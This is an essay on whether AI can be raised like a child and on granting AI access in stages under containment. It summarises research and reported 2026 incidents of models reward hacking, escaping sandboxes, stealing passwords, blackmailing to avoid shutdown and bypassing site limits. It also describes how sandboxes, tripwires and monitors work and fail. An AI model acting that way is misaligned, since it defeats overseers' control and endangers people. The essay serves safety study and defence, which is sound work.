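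He supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a mechanism that triggers fur growth in response. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly needs more machinery than one that is kind regardless. Developers who don't know how to build the simpler kind can't avoid the problem by relying on upbringing.

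A mind's response to its upbringing also needn't resemble what it was taught. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop a language with a full grammar that nobody taught them, while Soviet schools failed to produce selfless workers. As an extreme example, Yudkowsky writes that an AI that only maximises the number of paperclips would still grow up to do so if loving parents raised it.

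In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI like a human child wouldn't be enough. He asked whether Yudkowsky would at least accept that a grown AI depends on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky replied that it does, in whatever way its programmers made the young AI depend on its environment.

They agreed that experience matters, but the difficult question is how a particular learner turns experience into behaviour. Suppose the laboratory praises its assistant whenever it reports a spoiled sample. One learner might learn to report spoiled samples, while another might learn to report samples as spoiled to earn praise, even when they are fine. Both had the same upbringing, and nobody could tell them apart until a day when no samples had spoiled.

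Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the objection for modern systems in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human brains are predisposed to both cruelty and kindness, and that an AI with a different design and origin would respond differently to the same schooling. One example they give is ChatGPT leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis. They accept that language models learn to imitate people, but argue that imitating a drunk person doesn't make an AI drunk.

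That is true, but a model that imitated a drunk while moving a robot arm would put the people nearby in just as much danger. Imitated kindness would likewise protect people while it lasted, though it might stop when the surroundings or the rewards change. Experiments can partly test whether it does.

### Whether one lesson affects other behaviour

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's emotional responses line by line, and asked whether they would really write the code for a sullen teenager. A language model instead learns its responses from text in which people constantly return favours, hold grudges and feel guilty, so it may acquire something like the mechanisms behind human emotions without anyone building them. If it has, teaching it about one kind of behaviour should affect others too, as can happen with people.

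The first evidence that an AI's training can shape its wider behavior came from models that had learned to behave badly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call broad misconduct that results from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly released models. They rewarded the models for passing tests on programming problems but left loopholes, such as a command that ends the program with a success signal before any test has run. Most of the models learned to cheat. The researchers then tested them in unrelated situations and found that the misconduct had spread, but very unevenly. In one situation,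 an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by inventing a legal violation and blaming a colleague. One model with 7 billion weights did this in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three other tests.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. The five runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale combining ten measures of misconduct. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned to cheat.

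Similarly, a child who bluffs in a card game doesn't become a liar, because the rules allow bluffing. The result makes sense if the model has learned from human writing that cheating goes with bad character, and that permission changes what counts as cheating. It would be surprising in a machine with nothing resembling human responses. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same kind of permission.

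Rewards can also teach a model to misbehave when that could earn a high reward but behave well otherwise, a pattern that doesn't look much like a bad character. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulations based on recent security incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems, even after describing them as real. The version they started from never made such attacks. But when no grader was present and misconduct wouldn't earn a high reward, the trained model behaved well. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

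This experiment supports Hanson's point by showing how much experience can change a model. It also supports Yudkowsky's, because the model learned to do almost anything for a high score, which nobody would want a programming course to teach. A laboratory that tested the model only on ordinary conversations would probably have trusted it.

Good behaviour can spread as well. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour only on health topics. The model then did better on tests unrelated to health, with less deception and less reward hacking.

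### What models learn from stories about AI

Children learn from stories as well as from rewards, and a language model's training text includes many stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of extra documents in which AIs faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

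The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each of which put an AI in a tempting position and offered a good option and a bad one. The extra documents covered the situations in the table's middle column but not those in its last column.

| What the model read | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
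| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations, while the effect of the documents about bad behaviour didn't. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model, at 45%, had little preference either way.

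Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the situations the documents covered, the model that had read about good AIs still made bad choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away later.

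Choosing an answer is much easier than behaving well over a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up with a more capable model, similar to o4-mini. One copy read about 340 million tokens of the good documents, another read the same amount of the bad ones, and a third read neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The copies still differed on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. In most of the conversation tests, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour. When acting as agents, the three copies did about equally well on average. Tice and colleagues used far more text, roughly 5.5 billion tokens, so a larger amount might have had more effect here.

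Training an AI on examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than training it on examples of the behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude models that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

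The researchers got the same result with very different training examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. They used only 3 million tokens of these, compared with 85 million for the larger set of examples. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

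Explanations and examples also work better together. Anthropic taught two openly released models a set of principles and then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, and neither step alone reduced it nearly as much.

Many parents would recognise this approach, and its success is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Yudkowsky's objection, because a machine with nothing that responds to moral teaching shouldn't behave better in a blackmail scenario after giving advice about somebody else's problem. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the comparison with a drunk impersonator. Some of its good behaviour seems to have been part of a character it had learned to play.

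### When rewards contradict the lessons

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a similar conflict in a fictional world where an AI assigns ships to trade routes. A model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the researchers later gave it cases where the charter and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

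They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the correct answer was to break the charter for profit. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

Like the assistant that the laboratory praised for reporting spoiled samples, this model could have learned either of two motives. Both fit the other 8,028 examples. The motives conflicted only in the 164, where the profit motive always led to the right answer. The model's response is therefore less perverse than the 2% suggests. It is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on education, because reward and good behaviour conflict in every loophole in a training task.

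The lessons also carried over poorly to rules the model had read about but never practised. In another experiment, the training examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the ones they tested.

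A lesson can even backfire. Before training Llama to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained some copies on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These copies adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, all higher than any of the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs scoring highest would be 1 in 126.

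A short instruction with much the same message had prevented the misconduct from spreading. The documents changed the model's stated belief but not the behaviour that belief was supposed to control, so the belief was a detached lever in Yudkowsky's sense. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents failed because they had to override a link the model had already learned between cheating and bad behaviour. Documents that created a new link, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, did affect the model as intended.

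Later training can also make a bad lesson harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it.

Language models therefore respond to upbringing, sometimes much as a child would. But after a few rewards for acting against a lesson, they can stop following it while still reciting it, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which lessons will last. Teaching models well is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify removing the limits on their access.

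### Who the parents are

People who recommend a good upbringing don't always say what they mean by one. In *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, Croeser and Eckersley (2019) complain that researchers who compare robots to infants write about "the caregiver" without taking on that role themselves. Croeser and Eckersley prefer theories of parenting from outside the conventional family, especially from parents who expect their children to have very different lives and aims from their own.

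Some of their advice is practical. Training data will be as flawed as the world it comes from, so developers should expect models to learn prejudice and deceit, and should guide the models as parents guide a child who sees racism or violence. Tice and colleagues' results give this some support, since the model trained on ordinary web text made more bad choices than the one trained on text with little about AI.

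Croeser and Eckersley also want developers to allow for AI that is radically different from people and to reconsider how much they control it. This is harder to accept, because an AI might differ from people by not caring whether they get hurt. Parents can tolerate a child who rejects their politics or plans because the child still shares most human needs and feelings. Croeser and Eckersley say that parents must keep their children from harming others, but they don't explain how to do this with an AI that is more capable than its developers.

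They also point out that a child remains the same person after a lesson, while retraining a model may erase what the earlier version had learned. This could be a serious moral problem if AI systems ever become conscious. For safety, the difference is an advantage, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before a bad lesson and go back to it, which parents can't do with a child. Qi and colleagues, for example, still had the version of their model that never attacked anyone.

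In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson discusses a story by Ted Chiang in which people spend years raising digital creatures. She contrasts helicopter parents, who keep their children away from danger, with free-range parents, who trust them to manage risks. Containment is the helicopter approach. Stinson suggests that an AI with enough experience of the physical and social world might one day deserve to make its own decisions, as a teenager does.

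Parents who trust a teenager take a limited risk, because they know from their own youth roughly how teenagers think, and they are trusting only one person. A developer who trusts a model may be trusting 10,000 copies of a system that behaves well only when it is being graded. Stinson also argues that an AI that needs human help would have to understand people's goals and values. This is probably true, but an AI could understand people's values without sharing them, as a swindler does with his victims.

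Her worry about the parents is more convincing. She thinks an AI is less likely to seize power on its own than to help a technology company raise its share price by manipulating elections and public opinion. An AI that perfectly learned what it was taught would still be dangerous if its teachers had bad aims. Bieger and colleagues explicitly left human misuse out of their argument, so they don't address this danger.

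De Kai, a computer scientist who built an early online translation system, argues in his book *Raising AI* that the public are AI's parents, because AI copies people the way children copy their parents. He urges readers to influence the algorithms behind their news feeds by engaging with more varied content, and to organise the way parents at a school do.

One reviewer likes the idea of raising AI but disagrees with De Kai that users are the parents. The reviewer points out that children also copy their classmates and neighbours, and that a parent has responsibility for the child and control over its early surroundings, while users have neither. In the reviewer's version, research scientists resemble evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who train a model are its early parents, the companies that deploy it take over later, and users are the community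 it grows up in.

This division fits the experiments better than De Kai's does. The 164 examples had more influence on the ship dispatcher than 190 million tokens of reading did, so whoever chooses the final examples and rewards has a lot of power. The public still has some influence through what it writes about AI and through its use of products like Cursor's coding model, which Cursor retrains on users' interactions. But the company decides which interactions count and what to reward.

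Unlike a parent, an AI company can choose the learner's design as well as its education, so it has less excuse for blaming a bad result on the learner's nature. The laboratory with the freezer has much less influence because its assistant arrived already trained. It is more like an employer who hires an adult and has to rely largely on references from the parents.

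## Granting access in stages

An employer who knows a new technician only through references starts them on supervised work and gives them more keys if it goes well. The laboratory can do the same with its assistant. It gives the assistant the least access its current job requires and tests it with that access. Then it opens one more channel, watches what happens, and closes the channel if something goes wrong.

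Security engineers call the first rule *least privilege*, and Babcock and colleagues suggested it for AI in 2016. Opening one channel at a time makes failures easier to trace. If the laboratory gave the AI access to the web and the freezer's controls on the same day and the samples thawed, the cause could be a misleading web page, a bad command or both.

| New access | Test before granting it | Limit at first | Reason to withdraw it |
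|---|---|---|---|
| Typed questions on a sealed computer | Questions with known answers | A second person reads any advice about samples | Confident advice that would ruin samples |
| Reading the web | Invented pages with planted instructions | Saved copies of approved pages | It follows a planted instruction |
| Running commands | A copy of the control software with no freezer attached | One freezer of spare samples, set between −90 and −70 degrees | It tries to get around a block |
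| Moving a robot arm | A simulator, then empty trays | Low speed and force, with nobody in reach | A movement that would have spilled a full tray |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar order for the tests themselves, with simulation first and then a sandbox that imitates outside services. The simulation can include fake websites, documents and emails that contain secrets and malicious instructions. The survey recommends two sandboxes, one to test whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether somebody can induce it to bypass its restrictions. The laboratory needs both because an agent that never misbehaves on its own may still follow malicious instructions on a web page.

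Even a well-designed limit can have a gap. Willison (2026) describes how Claude's page-reading tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. This should stop an attacker from getting the model to build an address that contains private data. In July, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the design.

To withdraw access, the laboratory has to unplug the cable, change the passwords and restore the computer from an earlier copy, because the assistant may have left notes, scheduled commands or copied passwords. The laboratory should wait until last to open channels whose effects it can't undo, such as email.

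### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable AI whose only aim is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code on the console. The AI might do the same, then find that a flaw in the surrounding software allows an even higher score, and eventually run code on the server itself. It could get there without resenting its container, just by continuing to do what had raised its score, much as Mythos 5 kept pursuing its exercise into real systems.

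They set out six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended channels in and out, including radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk.
- It keeps the system from altering the logs, so that they show what it really did.
- It has tripwires, which are checks that shut the system down if it does something it shouldn't, and which the system can neither remove nor study in detail.
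- It can repeat a run exactly, so that people can investigate odd behaviour.
- It can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It keeps simultaneous tests from communicating with one another.

Unplugging the network cable helps meet the first requirement but does almost nothing for the others. Staff may also plug it back in to get around a technical problem. The fourth requirement becomes harder to meet once the assistant reads the web, because a page may have changed by the time somebody repeats the run. The laboratory would have to save every page the assistant saw.

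Babcock and colleagues also classify containment by how much it hinders work with the system. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, as with an oracle that can only choose from a few prepared answers. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for systems that could improve themselves.

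Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, looked up the security records of the main sandboxing products and found that every one they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They therefore recommend using several barriers of different kinds. If three barriers each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If all three depend on the same faulty software, that chance could be as high as 1%.

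The 2017 paper presents containment as a way to test and develop systems until they have good values and accept correction, rather than a long-term solution.

### Starting in a simulated world

A developer could also let a system grow up in a simulated world before giving it any access to the real one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes to keep an agent from trying to escape such a simulation by defining its goal entirely in terms of the simulated world. The agent should then have no wish to escape, just as people whose aims concern the real world have no wish to escape into a computer game.

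The agent might still offer to work for the people watching if they improved its simulated world in return. The paper therefore has the simulation finish before anyone looks at the results, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's design settles the oracle's reward before anyone reads its answer. But the proposal requires designers to specify a goal exactly, which developers of language models can't do.

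Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes developing brain-like AI through repeated tests in simulated worlds. LOVE ("Learning Other's Values or Empowerment") is meant to improve on the brain's own mechanisms for empathy and altruism. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about the detached lever, because the designers would work on the AI's internal mechanisms as well as its upbringing.

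A success in simulation would prove different things depending on what the developer does next. If the developer was testing a training method, they would use it again to train a new system in the real world, and would have to hope that it produced the same character there. If they were testing one particular system, they would move that system into the real world, where it would immediately face distribution shift.

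*AI in a vat* (2025) points out that an AI's behaviour in a simulation carries over to the real world only if the simulation reproduces the relevant parts of that world accurately. It also finds a trade-off between how efficiently a simulated world runs and how easily people can interpret it. Another drawback of realism is that a more accurate simulation gives the AI inside it more clues about the real world.

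Cannell's proposal suits a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already read about the real world, so nobody can keep that world secret from it. Training in simulations could also lead a system to mistake the real world for another simulation. Mythos 5 made this mistake about the real internet, and a system trained only in simulations would have more reason to make it.

### What a clean record proves

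Suppose the assistant completes 1,000 independent trials on the copy of the control software without a dangerous error. If the chance of such an error in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. The laboratory can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, the assistant would make about 3,000 dangerous errors in a million actions.

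The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show it. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials give an upper limit of 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million clean trials. At four minutes each, roughly the length of Zhu and colleagues' simulated robot runs, a single real arm would have to run continuously for about 23 years. Software tests are easier because many copies can run at once.

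A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%. If the laboratory then changed the assistant to fix the problem, it would, strictly speaking, have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated tests often aren't. If the 1,000 trials are 50 tasks run 20 times each, and the assistant either always fails a task or never does, the laboratory has only 50 independent results and the upper limit is about 5.8%.

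An even bigger assumption is that the next stage resembles the last. A sealed assistant can't delete a file, so a clean record on the sealed computer is no evidence that it wouldn't delete one if it could. If 95% of the situations at the next stage are like those in the test and 5% are new, the failure rate in the new ones could be anything up to 100%, so the upper limit for the whole stage is 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. If only 1% of situations are new, the limit is about 1.3%. This is the main statistical argument for small steps, though it assumes that the assistant behaves as before in familiar situations.

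The 2026 incidents show how much the rate of incidents can depend on access. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding an incident. But when the British testers deliberately switched on internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond what they intended in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The two figures come from different tests and count different things, and most of the runs in the first group may have had no open connection. Still, a developer who used the first rate to predict the second would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

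*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains which failures staging can reveal. If individual systems make more unrelated errors as their access widens, developers should see the number of errors rise before many coincide. But a system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm will show no problems before the stage that provides one, and its copies may then all act at once.

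### What the laboratories changed in 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its records. In August, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

Anthropic added a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes, and it has models try to break out of its isolation software so that it can repair the weaknesses they find.

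Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to similar practices. Their sandboxes have no internet access by default, and the organisations check this before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, they have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that each exercise is solvable, since models often leave the permitted area when a task is impossible. They phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may be false.

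According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This backstop is useful but slow. An agent that acts every 30 seconds could take 60 more actions in half an hour. When the classifier recognises the danger, blocking an action before it runs is much better.

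Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused some work, but that neither is stopping.

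The early results are mildly encouraging. Anthropic scanned recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. Such a scan can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did in July.

The October suspension suggests that the August measures were too narrow. They concentrated on cybersecurity tests, but the model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police during a different kind of test. It did so in July, before the measures, so the tip shows only that similar risks existed outside the tests they covered.

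### What containment costs

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It had also discarded three days of one model's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. These measures took a lot of time and staff, though some of them improved training as well as containment.

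Isolation also makes tests less realistic, which can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

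People usually worry that models will behave better when they notice a test, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's small experiment. But scores can be too high or too low, so the laboratory can't correct a good score by subtracting a fixed amount. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

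Monitoring an AI's actions also requires people to review the alarms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and after a few weeks of false alarms even a conscientious reviewer may start doing so.

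Something similar has happened with training environments. Anthropic flagged over 10% of those in use during its freeze, for problems ranging from broken tasks to loopholes that rewarded cheating. It says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether tiredness was the reason.

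Inconvenient limits also tempt people to remove them. Babcock and colleagues warn that a researcher may break an essential part of a container to get around a restriction. The laboratory can reduce both problems by requiring approval only for irreversible actions.

### Whether isolation can keep up

Clymer and colleagues rated different ways of arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They considered isolation highly practical and thought it could give strong assurance, but they doubted that it would work for very powerful systems. They rated it "weak" on that point in a heading but "moderate" in the explanation underneath. They reasoned that isolation would make systems less useful, because most intellectual work requires contact with the world and isolated systems couldn't automate half of it.

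Events have supported that reason. Companies still sell agents that browse the web after the incidents, because many customers would have little use for agents that couldn't.

The rating for practicality now seems too high, because isolation is practical only if somebody keeps checking that it is in place. Sealing a test environment is technically easy, but the environments involved in Anthropic's four incidents were open, and the earliest incident went unnoticed for months.

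It has also become less certain that isolation will hold. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to be able to show a wide margin between what a model could do and what an escape would require. GPT-4, in their example, seemed far from being able to copy its own weights out. They also anticipated that models might one day evade even the best practical controls. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Isolation therefore scales poorly, because it gives up more useful work as models improve and because better models are better at finding the gaps.

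### Why childproofing is easier

Parents take down the stair gate once a child can manage the stairs, and they don't need 1,000 trials to decide. A child's skill and caution tend to grow together because falling hurts. As far as anyone knows, an AI assistant that thaws frozen samples by mistake feels no pain from the error.

Skill is also much quicker to measure than judgement. One success shows that a model can operate the freezer, but it takes thousands of trials to show that it will hardly ever misuse the controls. Nobody can list every situation those trials should cover, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A model can therefore become skilled enough for the next stage long before there is good evidence that it should be given that access.

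Parents also raise the same child from year to year, while the laboratory's supplier may replace the model between two stages. The old model's record is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Three million trials would take 300 days at 10,000 a day, and few models stay current for that long. Cursor's coding model gets a new version every five hours, so each version would complete only about 2,000 trials. That is enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.14%.

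When a new model arrives, the laboratory should start it on the copy of the control software, however well it scores on benchmarks. The old model can keep managing the freezer in the meantime. The new one should move through the stages faster because the laboratory has already built the tests.
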